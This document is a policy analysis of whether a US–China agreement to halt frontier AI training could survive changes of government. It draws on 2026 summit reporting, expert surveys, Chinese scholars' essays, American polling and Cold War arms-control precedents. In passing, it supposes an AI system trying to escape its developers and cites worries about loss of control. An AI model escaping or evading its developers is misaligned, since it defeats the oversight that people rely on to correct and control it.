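Trump said he and Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). He also warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call for human control. If both governments accepted a guardrail but neither enforced it by regulation, it would depend on companies complying voluntarily.

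Bessent was more specific, but only about military AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he counted the agreement among the trip's major achievements. In a single sentence, he said first that humans must take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI may not act on its own in "major military actions". Later in the interview he again mentioned only major operations. An automatic air defense system that shoots down a drone would probably violate the first version but not the second.

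In the Chinese account, as Thorbecke reports it, the two countries would keep AI "always under human control", which repeats what Xi had said in Shanghai in July. This is broader than Bessent's version because it is not confined to the military. It is also vaguer, since it could cover weapons, chatbots or a system trying to escape its developers.

None of this produced an agreed sentence on military AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) reports that the agreement Bessent described appeared in no written statement released after the talks. If both governments confirmed his account, the agreement would reach the third level and cover a wider subject than the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons. But a new American administration could read the Lima sentence in statements both governments published, while for the Shenzhen agreement it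 would have a television interview given by an earlier administration's Treasury secretary.

### The rivalry continued

On the Monday before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also covered data centers outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best China could buy under license, and that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while they tried to develop their own chips.

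Bessent did not think the competition threatened the military agreement. In the same interview he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberattacks. He may be right about the military agreement, because keeping a person in charge of major operations does not require either country to train a weaker model. A halt trigger is harder to separate from the competition. It would freeze the lead that Bessent regards as a defense, and Beijing, which has less computing power because of American controls, would suspect that the freeze was meant to keep it behind.

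The timing of the chip measures suggests that the administration would not trade export controls for progress on AI safety, which is what Sheehan recommends. It also suggests that the dialogue could survive new restrictions announced in the same week as a summit, at least for a few days. The two presidents still expected to meet in Miami in mid-December, with the tariff truce unsettled.

### New capabilities or the need for summit results

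A change of party explains little of this record. The talks stopped under Biden, a Democrat whose government had signed the Bletchley Declaration, and restarted under Trump, a Republican who had revoked Biden's AI order. Trump was president both when the US government left loss of control out of its AI plan and when it agreed to discuss AI's risks with China.

New capabilities explain the AI talks better than the leaders' wish for a pleasant summit does. Trump and Xi also wanted good news from their 2025 meeting in Busan, but they did not announce AI talks there. By the time they met in Beijing, Mythos had shown what a model could do to ordinary software, and Bessent gave a reason for the talks that fitted that danger. The June restrictions also support this explanation, because a president who wanted only a pleasant summit had no need to take American models off the market. The comparison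 with Busan is imperfect, though, because a state visit involves more preparation than a meeting held to end a tariff fight, which gives staff more time to find items for the agenda.

The rival explanation is that both leaders wanted something to announce, and AI talks required little of them. The September agreement seems to fit this explanation, since it names no risk or threshold, and the Chinese text lists it just before two pandas for Zoo Atlanta. ChinaTechNews described the visit as having more pomp than substance. Biden and Xi also announced AI talks at their 2023 Woodside summit, more than two years before Mythos, and those talks were held once. Trump was calling fears about AI a conspiracy in the same month that his government set up a dialogue about them.

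Both explanations are probably right about different parts of the record. Fear of what the new models could do put AI on the agenda and explains what Washington did to its own companies. The governments timed their announcements around summits, and their wish for agreement left the wording with little substance. On the American side, Bessent and a few other officials may also have felt the fear more than the president did. If so, it would be easier to lose than a change in national policy, because it could disappear when those officials left the government.

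The fear that returned in 2026 was mainly of hackers and other outsiders with powerful models. American officials dropped loss of control from their policy texts in 2025, and it has not reappeared in anything they have agreed with China since, although Xi now speaks of it. Governments can respond to hackers by patching software and limiting access to models, so this fear may fade as defenses improve. If a future model did something alarming on its own, the older fear of losing control could quickly return, whoever was president.

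## Expert panels and opinion polls on what can withstand rivalry

Former negotiators have views on which subjects of discussion between Washington and Beijing would survive the next quarrel. Pollsters haven't necessarily asked American voters whether they would mind if a new president dropped a halt trigger, but they have asked closely related questions. The official record can't settle either matter, because it shows only what the two governments have been willing to discuss.

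### Thirteen experts and twelve topics

Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat and a fellow at the research organization GovAI, polled two small groups of experts. He published the results in the ChinaTalk newsletter in September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. One group consisted of seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump and Biden. The other consisted of six people involved in Track II talks on AI safety.

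All 13 rated twelve possible topics for government talks for feasibility and value, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Feasibility meant the chance that talks could make meaningful progress, given the many ways US–China dialogues fail. Value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Kimmel took some of the topics from Siddiqui and colleagues and others from press coverage of the May announcement.

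The former officials gave only two topics better than even odds of productive talks. One was nuclear risk, about which Biden and Xi had already agreed on a sentence in Lima. The other was using new AI models to close security holes in open-source software. The officials scored topics out of five, so "better than even" presumably means an average above the midpoint. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

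Four topics led when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

- AI help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

Kimmel thinks the first three did well because experts can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests mostly align. But only nuclear risk appears on both lists. The former officials doubted that talks on the other three would make progress, and those topics ranked at the top partly because the panel thought they mattered. The combined score may help a diplomat decide what to raise first, but it is a poor guide to which topics can withstand hostility, because a topic with poor prospects can still score well if it is rated as valuable enough.

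Loss of control is not among the four highest-ranked items, three of which concern weapons or outsiders who misuse AI. The two governments resumed talks in May because of a similar fear, but that fear gives them little reason to stop training AI.

### Why the negotiators were gloomier

Kimmel traces the difference to the former officials' experience. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended several military and law enforcement dialogues as well as talks on climate change. Beijing had also pulled back after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade and after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese jet. The climate talks are the most worrying case for a halt trigger, because Beijing suspended them over an unrelated dispute even though both governments had described climate change as a common problem.

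The groups probably also differed before they gained this experience. People join Track II talks because they think talking is worthwhile, and the Chinese experts they meet there don't have to defend a government position. Former officials may know less about what advanced models can do. The former officials' ratings are therefore more useful for judging feasibility, and the Track II group's for judging value.

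Thirteen people are too few for a precise ranking. In a group of seven, one person who changes a rating from 2 to 4 moves the average by almost 0.3. If the ratings in that group had a standard deviation of one point, then even for a random sample the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.9 points either side of the average, on a scale only four points long. Kimmel's sample was not random, because the participants came from personal contacts and, in the Track II group, referrals. The gap between the groups is better supported than the order of the topics, since it appeared on almost every topic. But the same people rated all twelve topics, so one or two habitual optimists among six could account for much of the gap. All seven former officials had worked for the American side, and feasibility depends just as much on Beijing.

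The panel rated the prospects for productive talks, which are far less than a duty to halt. Kimmel calls one scenario "wide-eyed" for envisioning a training pause with China by 2029, and warns that Beijing may see such proposals as a covert way to contain it. Kimmel thinks China is racing for nuclear parity rather than negotiating limits while it is behind, and will probably treat AI the same way.

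### What Chinese scholars call shared

Several Chinese scholars published essays on AI cooperation around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. They agree with Kimmel's panel about biology and non-state actors, and some put more emphasis on loss of control.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS lists it first among the technical risks both countries face. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), Sun also lists biological risks, terrorists' use of AI and deepfakes, and hopes the two countries might come to see themselves as "co-risk bearers". Researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, go further. They warn that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises, and argue that only China and the United States can lead the world toward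 effective rules. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, summarizes their essay in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, puts other dangers first. Xiao names cybersecurity, biosecurity and misuse by non-state actors in *Framing AI as a Race Is Strategically Counterproductive for Global Risk Governance* (2026), and adds in *Beyond the AI Race* the danger that one government will mistake a malfunction for an attack. Both countries have reason to fear such a mistake, but the remedy is a phone line and people who trust it. A halt to training would do little about systems already in use.

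Alarm about an AI model can prompt calls for self-reliance as well as cooperation. CICIR's essay uses Mythos as an example of risks that have become a global issue. Three weeks later, Li Yan, who directs the CICIR president's office, drew a different lesson from the same model. *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026) describes Anthropic's limited release as an exclusive club that shuts out most countries, and concludes that China urgently needs its own technology. Li also recommends multilateral cooperation, but the fear in the essay is mostly of American power, and the US government can't share that fear.

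### The conditions they attach

In *Shared safety responsibility* (2026), Cai Cuihong of Fudan University calls for cooperation that is reciprocal, limited to high-risk issues such as cyberattacks and loss of control in autonomous systems, and open to the Global South. Under the reciprocity condition, China could accept shared vocabulary, compatible test formats and exchanges on methods, but not one country's test results as an international standard or intrusive audits of model weights and training data.

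Those terms would rule out an important feature of the trigger imagined earlier, that a declaration by either country's institute binds both countries. A trigger that required both institutes to agree could still meet Cai's conditions, but then either government could block it. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes a similar dilemma, in which Chinese experts would probably reject deep inspection of a model as a cover for spying, while promises made without inspection may be impossible to verify.

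Other conditions concern the wider relationship. Xiao asks Washington to stop treating China only as a rival in AI. Three Fudan University researchers, in *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), call chips the most readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity in the AI talks. Washington did badly on that test in November, when it tightened chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen summit. Sun asks for less in *Great Power Rivalry, Shared Responsibilities*, arguing for cooperation that is "functional rather than ideological". Sun thinks such cooperation can last because some risks require both countries to act whatever they think of each other.

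Sun also believes that American interest in AI cooperation does not depend on the party in power, because both governments promised to continue it after the Busan meeting of 2025. Those promises are weak evidence, since no government talks followed for almost a year. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese observers are deeply skeptical that American commitments last. Some worry that China could accept real limits and that a later Congress or president could then use the same arrangement as evidence that China was not complying. A Chinese leader who expects this has a reason to refuse a trigger from the start.

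These essays show what Chinese experts could say in public when their government wanted a successful summit. *AI Safety in China* notes that such views help shape the domestic debate but are not official policy. Several contributors wrote in English for foreign readers, and a scholar who considered the talks an American trap had less reason to publish that week. The essays therefore aren't evidence of how common that opinion is, or of whether party leaders worry more about losing control of AI or about falling behind. Surveys of the Chinese public would be less informative than American polls, because respondents may hesitate to contradict official policy and no Chinese leader has to win their votes.

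### What American voters worry about

About half of Americans have been more concerned than excited about AI since 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. The share who said "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, including in the latest survey, which polled 3,488 adults in June 2026.

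The figure barely changed after Mythos arrived that spring. Fear of job losses has grown more clearly, with 71% now expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. A halt to frontier training might slow job losses, but neither government has proposed one for that reason, and Beijing has not named American unemployment as a danger to China.

Party differences have changed more than the national total. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, used the same Pew question in a survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025. Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021, but their concern fell after 2023 while Democrats' concern rose, and the two met at about half. (Pew counts independents who lean toward a party with that party.)

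Two surveys from 2026 suggest that Republicans may since have become more favorable to AI than Democrats. The Annenberg Public Policy Center polled 1,330 citizens between February and March and asked those with jobs whether they worried about losing work or hours to AI. In May, Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* (2026) reported how people's opinion of AI had changed over the previous year.

| Answer | Date | Republicans | Democrats | Source |
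| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2023 | 59% | 46% | Anderson and Bishop |
| The same | June 2025 | 50% | 51% | Anderson and Bishop |
| Worried about losing work or hours to AI (employed people) | February–March 2026 | 32% | 50% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Opinion of AI more positive than a year ago | May 2026 | 44% | 35% | Axios |

The last two rows measure different things from the first two, so they can't show whether the trend continued. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* (2026), which used Ipsos data, still found in February that Republicans and Democrats held largely the same views on AI's progress and promise.

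### Slowing down, with China in the question

Majorities in both parties favor some restraint on AI. An early poll by America's New Majority Project, taken after the White House published its 2022 blueprint for AI rights, found that 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats preferred policies that limit rapid AI development. The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* describes an AI Policy Institute poll in which 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats supported a formal review of the most advanced models before wide release.

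Pollsters have also asked voters to weigh caution on AI against competition with China. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of registered voters, 8 in 10 favored careful development to manage risks, while 2 in 10 favored rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority preferred stricter rules even at the risk of giving up the lead to China, though Republicans were clearly more opposed to regulation than Democrats.

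The April result appears to show a split between the parties that the early poll did not, but the wording may be part of the reason. America's New Majority Project had already found that mentioning a Chinese lead weakens support for restrictions.

In all of these questions, China appears only as the competitor that might get ahead. The closest repeated measure of support for a deal with Beijing concerns weapons. The University of Maryland asked people to consider arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Support fell from 81% in 2024 to 74% in the later survey, with Republicans at 75% and Democrats at 77%. These results are encouraging for the general idea of a treaty, but respondents did not have to rely on China's promises.

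If a trigger relied on national testing institutes, Americans would have to trust China to test its own companies' models. In March 2025, Anderson and Bishop report, 81% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats distrusted China to regulate AI effectively. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that only 17% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats thought the United States was ahead of China in AI, and that more people in each party thought China was ahead. An opponent of a trigger could tell voters that it would lock in a Chinese lead, and many would find that plausible even though American models are ahead. Survey experiments that vary the terms of a deal are better evidence of whether this argument would work.

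### The November midterms

AI was a newly prominent issue in the November 2026 US midterm elections. The law firm WilmerHale expects it to top the new Congress's agenda (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026). Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills that they blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. A president could respond to all three complaints without talking to China or stopping any training runs.

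Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) reports that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, and that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly while groups that favor safety rules did well. Politicians may conclude that they can restrain AI companies without losing their seats, which would make a halt trigger easier to defend. But if AI rarely decided a race, they could just as well conclude that abandoning a trigger would lose them few votes.

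### Would voters hold a successor to it?

Concern about AI is only mildly partisan so far, but trust in the government to handle it already depends heavily on party. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* found in February 2026 that the parties had switched places, with Democrats now less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. Axios suggests that Trump's enthusiasm for AI may be reassuring Republicans.

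If voters take their cue from the president, the next change of party could reverse these positions again. The new president's supporters would then tend to trust the government's approach to AI, whether it kept the trigger or dropped it. The other party might object, but mostly for its own reasons. Distrust of China would be a more constant problem, since large majorities in both parties share it.

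Public concern about AI did not protect Biden's AI order. Republicans were the more concerned party in Pew's surveys throughout his presidency, yet a Republican president revoked the order.

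## Earlier agreements between rivals that met a change of government

Trump revoked Biden's AI order with a signature and did not have to explain the decision to any foreign government. A halt trigger, by contrast, would be an international commitment, and the United States has made many of those with rivals. Seven of them, made between 1972 and 2015, were followed by at least one change of party in the White House. Three lasted more than thirty years, and two of those are still in force. Three others date from 2015. By the end of 2018, Trump had left one of these and announced that he would leave another, and his officials had accused China of breaking the third.

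### Seven commitments

Some of the seven dealt with a shared fear. In others, one side was afraid and the other wanted something in return.

| Commitment | Danger | How far both sides feared it | Legal form in the US | Verification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972: US and Soviet warships keep clear of each other | A collision that leads to war | Strongly | Executive agreement | Crews see violations; the navies meet yearly |
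| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972: the US and the Soviet Union build almost no defenses against long-range missiles | Defenses that speed up the arms race or tempt one side to strike first | Strongly in 1972; later disputed in Washington | Treaty, approved 88–2 by the Senate | Satellites |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987: neither has ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | A nuclear attack with minutes of warning | Each mostly feared the other's missiles | Treaty, approved 93–5 by the Senate | Satellites; on-site inspections until 2001 |
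| Nuclear test moratorium, 1992: the US stops explosive tests, as Moscow already had and China later did | A continuing arms race and more nuclear states | Partly | A law, later mainly policy | Seismic stations |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015: Iran limits its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions | An Iranian bomb | Hardly; Iran wanted the relief | Unsigned political commitment | International inspectors |
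| Paris climate agreement, 2015: each country sets its own targets | Climate change | Both named it, but with unequal urgency | Executive agreement | National reports, which experts review |
| US–China cyber pledge, 2015: neither steals trade secrets to help its companies | Commercial theft | Hardly; China mainly feared sanctions | Matching public statements | None |

Below, a commitment counts as having survived a change of party only if the new president kept it until leaving office, so none has yet survived the change of January 2025.

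| Commitment | In force for the US | Changes of US party survived | How it ended, or its present state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Since May 1972 | 7 | Still in force, now with Russia |
| ABM Treaty | October 1972 to June 2002 | 3 | George W. Bush left in order to build defenses |
| INF Treaty | June 1988 to August 2019 | 3 | Trump left after Washington accused Russia of cheating |
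| Nuclear test moratorium | Since autumn 1992 | 5 | No explosive test by the end of 2025, although Trump called for testing that October |
| Iran nuclear deal | January 2016 to May 2018 | 0 | Trump left; Iran later exceeded its limits |
| Paris climate agreement | November 2016 to November 2020, and February 2021 to January 2026 | 0 | Trump left twice; Biden rejoined in between |
| Cyber pledge | Since September 2015, on paper | 0 | Neither side renounced it; Washington accused Beijing of breaking it in 2018 |

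Of the two commitments based on the strongest shared fears, one lasted almost 30 years and the other has lasted 54 years so far. Barack Obama's government made all three of the weakest commitments, and Donald Trump's inherited them. Seven cases are too few to separate the effect of fear from the effect of a bitter handover between those two presidents.

A more formal legal status does not necessarily make an agreement last longer. American and Soviet officials signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement and the ABM Treaty one day apart, at the same Moscow summit. The naval agreement never went to the Senate and is still in force. The ABM Treaty was approved by 88 senators, but one president was later able to end it.

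### A naval agreement that cost nobody anything

In the late 1960s American and Soviet ships sometimes bumped each other at sea, and aircraft from both sides made threatening passes. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Washington proposed talks in March 1968 and Moscow accepted in November 1970. The navies then needed only two rounds of talks, one in each capital. The two governments signed an agreement to prevent such incidents on 25 May 1972, and it took effect that day (State Department, *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas*, 1972). A year later they added a protocol to protect civilian ships from mock attacks (State Department, same title, 1973).

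The rules require careful seamanship. Captains must avoid collisions and stay out of the other side's formations. They may not aim guns or missile launchers at its ships in mock attacks, or shine searchlights onto their bridges. Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed minimum distance between ships, but the Americans refused, so the safe distance is largely left to the captain's judgment.

Compliance is easy to check because the crew in danger sees the violation. Naval attachés pass on complaints, and officers of both navies discuss them privately at yearly meetings. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. In 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea, in waters Moscow claimed, and neither government left the agreement.

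Any president could have ended the agreement on six months' notice, but none had a reason to, because it protected American sailors without making the navy give up anything it wanted to keep. The people who felt the fear behind the agreement most directly were career officers, who stayed in their posts when presidents left.

The naval agreement's nearest counterpart in AI is the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026. The naval agreement is much less like a halt trigger, because it requires navies to keep their distance but doesn't limit how many ships they build.

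### The ABM Treaty and a president with a different fear

Soviet leaders at first insisted that missile defense was harmless. When American officials proposed limiting it at a 1967 summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, Premier Alexei Kosygin replied that defense was moral and attack was not.

The Americans argued that missile defenses would make both countries less safe. If one country could shoot down most of its rival's missiles, the rival would build more of them. In a crisis, the country with good defenses might also be tempted to strike first, expecting to stop whatever missiles its rival had left. Within five years Moscow accepted enough of this argument to sign a treaty, though it probably also feared that American engineers would build the better defense. The treaty let each country protect two sites with up to 100 interceptors at each, and in 1974 they cut this to one site.

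The treaty survived serious trouble in the 1980s. President Reagan started a large missile defense research program in 1983, and his lawyers reinterpreted the treaty to allow more testing. Congress responded by refusing to fund tests that the traditional reading prohibited. The Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the treaty, admitted the violation in 1989 and took the radar down.

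After the Cold War, many Americans came to fear other attackers more than Moscow. North Korea fired a long-range rocket over Japan in August 1998. George W. Bush campaigned on missile defense, and in December 2001, eleven months after taking office, he gave Russia the required six months' notice that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He said the treaty kept the government from protecting Americans against missiles from terrorists or hostile small states.

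Bush considered nuclear war as terrible as Nixon had, but he believed the danger now came from elsewhere, and the treaty prohibited his remedy. A future president who feared hackers or a Chinese lead more than loss of control could likewise see a halt trigger as an obstacle to safety.

Bush also faced no obvious consequences at first. President Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the treaty ended, Russia abandoned START II, an agreement to remove multiple warheads from land-based missiles. In 2018 Putin presented new nuclear weapons as a response to American defenses. The arms competition that the 1972 negotiators had feared was slow to return, which made the treaty look less necessary in 2002 than it may have been.

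### A pledge that rivalry wore down

American officials had complained for years that Chinese hackers were stealing designs and business plans from US companies, and in the summer of 2015 Obama's government prepared sanctions. Beijing sent a senior security official to Washington. During Xi's state visit that September, the two presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. The agreement did not restrict the spying that both governments do for national security.

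FireEye, an American security company, reported in 2016 that break-ins by the Chinese groups it followed had become much rarer, but the pledge may not have been the reason. The fall had begun in 2014, before the pledge, and Xi was also reorganizing military units that had done some of the hacking. Trump's government reaffirmed the pledge at talks in October 2017, so it formally survived its first change of party.

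In March 2018 the US trade representative listed continuing cyber theft among the grounds for tariffs on China. That December the Justice Department charged two men, whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security, with hacking technology companies around the world. American officials said the hacking violated the pledge, and Beijing denied it.

Kimmel calls the pledge short-lived and unenforceable. Whether a theft breaks it depends on the thief's intent, and neither government trusts the other to judge that. A halt trigger could have the same problem if it covered training "intended" to produce a self-improving system, because a government could always claim that a company meant to build something else.

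Washington feared the theft, while Beijing feared the sanctions, so the two had never shared a fear. Once Trump imposed large tariffs anyway, Beijing had less to gain from restraint. The pledge lost its effect without a change of leader in China or a formal withdrawal by either side.

### Inspections, waiting periods and a halt that held

The INF Treaty and the Iran deal had the best inspections of the seven agreements, and Trump left both. Under the INF Treaty, Washington and Moscow destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and inspected each other's sites for another ten years. In 2014 Washington accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. Obama stayed in the treaty, hoping to bring Russia back into compliance. Trump, who was less patient, left in 2019. He also left because China, which had never joined, had built a large force of missiles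 that the treaty barred the United States from having. A halt agreement between the United States and China would have the same weakness if a third country came close to the frontier of AI.

Trump left the Iran deal in 2018 mainly because he objected to the bargain itself. Among other things, important limits would expire and it did not cover missiles. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, and Iran began to exceed them in 2019, the year after he left the deal. Inspection can show a new government that the other side is complying, but this is of little help if the new government doesn't want the deal.

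Negotiators made the Paris agreement harder to leave quickly. No member could give notice during the first three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice. Trump announced in June 2017 that he would leave, but the exit took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. Biden rejoined early in 2021. When Trump returned to office, the three years had long passed, so only the one-year notice period applied.

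Draft AI treaties also include withdrawal clauses, but the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement shows that a waiting period can do little. The Trump administration was dismantling domestic climate rules while the country was still a member. A waiting period would protect a halt only if the government kept enforcing the ban on training until withdrawal took effect.

The nuclear test moratorium is the most encouraging of the seven for supporters of a halt, because it stopped an activity that governments had used to build better weapons. It also required little sacrifice from the leader, the United States, which had carried out more than a thousand tests, more than any other country. Its laboratories could maintain the weapons with old data, computer simulations and experiments that caused no nuclear explosion. China had tested far less and did not stop until July 1996.

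A joint halt to frontier training would also favor the country that was ahead, and the one behind might want to finish a few more training runs first. A halt would be harder on AI companies than the end of test explosions was on weapons laboratories, though, because the laboratories had a tolerable substitute. AI companies could keep improving and selling their existing models, but they have no real substitute for training bigger ones.

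Even this halt has come under pressure. In October 2025, Trump called for nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later, his energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

### Breaks under the same two leaders

Biden and Xi were both in office when Beijing cut off several dialogues over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022. It canceled the meetings under a 1998 agreement on military safety at sea, the closest thing the United States and China have to the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Soviet officers had kept meeting with the US Navy through worse crises. The climate talks resumed after about three months, when Biden and Xi met in Bali. The regular military talks restarted only after the Woodside summit, more than a year after the break.

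The crisis telephone also failed in February 2023. After an American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, which the two militaries had set up for emergencies. Kimmel recounts that the Chinese military did not connect the call. China's defense ministry said afterward that the United States had not created the right atmosphere to talk.

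Neither government wanted an accidental clash, but that shared fear failed to keep a channel open. This may be partly because Chinese officials have long suspected that safety arrangements encourage American forces to operate near China. On that view, some remaining danger is useful because it keeps the Americans cautious.

A Chinese government could treat a halt trigger the same way, withholding test results for a few months to pressure Washington over Taiwan or chips even if it sincerely feared a runaway AI. American elections happen on known dates, but nobody could have planned for a break caused by a trip by the Speaker of the House.

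### How a president leaves, and what Congress can do

The US Constitution requires a two-thirds Senate vote to approve a treaty but has no rule for leaving one. In practice, presidents withdraw on their own authority after giving whatever notice the treaty requires.

The leading court case on the power to end treaties arose from President Carter's announcement in December 1978 that he would end the US defense treaty with Taiwan as part of recognizing the government in Beijing. Senator Barry Goldwater sued. The Supreme Court ordered the dismissal of the case in 1979 without deciding who had that power, and four of the nine justices thought courts should leave such disputes to the president and Congress. A federal judge also dismissed a suit that 32 members of the House brought against Bush over the ABM Treaty. A future president could end a halt trigger with the same power that Carter used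 to Beijing's benefit.

An executive agreement, which a president makes without the Senate, is at least as easy to leave. Obama joined the Paris agreement this way. The Iran deal had even less legal weight. Obama's State Department described it as a set of unsigned political commitments, so Trump did not have to give notice before leaving.

A signed but unratified treaty also gives weak protection. A country typically becomes a party to a treaty by ratifying it, not by signing it, as Bradley (2007) explains in *Unratified Treaties, Domestic Politics, and the U.S. Constitution*. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. A halt treaty that fell a few votes short of two thirds in the Senate would be in the same position.

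Congress can make leaving slower and more expensive, with mixed results:

- It can put the promise into a law. In 1992 Congress suspended nuclear tests, limited the number that could follow, and banned them after September 1996 unless another country tested. India and Pakistan did so in 1998, which is why the American moratorium now depends mainly on policy.
- It can refuse money, as it did when Reagan wanted to test missile defenses that the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty forbade.
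- It can demand warning. Congress required 120 days' notice before any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, under which members flew unarmed surveillance flights over each other. In 2020 Trump gave notice of withdrawal without waiting, and his lawyers called the requirement unconstitutional.
- It can demand a vote. A law of December 2023 forbids a president to leave NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. No court has tested it.

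Pressure from Congress can matter even without such a law. In *Book Talk*, an interview about research on changes of leader, Mattes (2023) attributes Trump's failure to leave NATO in his first term partly to overwhelming votes in Congress to support the alliance. Congress also stopped him from lifting sanctions on Russia. But a new halt trigger would have few supporters, whereas NATO had decades of support in both parties.

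The most useful of these methods for a halt trigger would probably be a law that forbids large training runs once the agreed test has been met. A new president could leave the agreement but would still need Congress to repeal the ban. But the president's officials would have to declare the test met and enforce the law, and a reluctant administration could refuse to do either.

Other democracies make it harder for a government to leave a treaty. Mattes mentions that a court stopped South Africa's government from leaving the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval, and the country is still a member. In China, the standing committee of the National People's Congress formally decides whether to end treaties, but it follows the party leadership, so it offers little protection if the leaders change their minds.

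### What larger samples show

Seven cases, all involving the United States, can't show how often a new government abandons what its predecessor promised. Three groups of political scientists have looked for patterns in larger datasets, though mostly in agreements between countries on better terms than the United States and China.

In *When Preferences and Commitments Collide* (2009), Grieco, Gelpi and Warren examined whether governments kept a promise to the International Monetary Fund after the executive moved from the right to the left, which they treated as a change in the country's preferences. Countries that accept Article VIII of the IMF's charter promise not to restrict current payments abroad, such as payments for imports.

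Countries that accept Article VIII differ in other ways from those that don't, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. Grieco and colleagues instead matched countries that signed with similar ones that did not, using a search algorithm to find the most evenly balanced comparison. A shift from a right-wing to a left-wing government weakened the effect of the promise, but the effect remained statistically significant. The promise therefore still partly bound successors who would not have made it.

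Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied alliances between pairs of countries from 1919 to 2001. They checked whether countries broke alliances before the scheduled end after a new leader came to power with support from different groups in society than the previous leader had. Such changes were associated with early exits in nondemocracies but had no effect on the chance of one in democracies.

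*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022) extended earlier work to United Nations votes, economic sanctions and trade. Its dataset covers countries with more than half a million people from 1919 to 2018. Democracies' policies were again at least as steady as those of nondemocracies, except on trade, where new leaders with different supporters changed policy in both kinds of country.

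Mattes gives two reasons for the steadiness. Democratic leaders need very large coalitions, so the supporters of one president overlap with those of the next, and legislatures, courts and officials constrain leaders who want to change policy sharply. Leeds and Mattes chose their four fields partly because they differ in how much the issue divides society and how much control the leader has over it. The exception for trade is a bad sign for a halt trigger, because a halt to frontier training would also create clear winners and losers who care a great deal. The June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models showed how much a president can do in AI policy without a new law.

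The losers from a halt would also be well organized. Some scholars think international commitments last because they mobilize citizens who want their government to comply. *International Institutions Mobilize* (2013), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, relays political scientist Stephen Chaudoin's objection that this account leaves out the people who stand to lose. With a halt, these would include some of the richest companies in the world.

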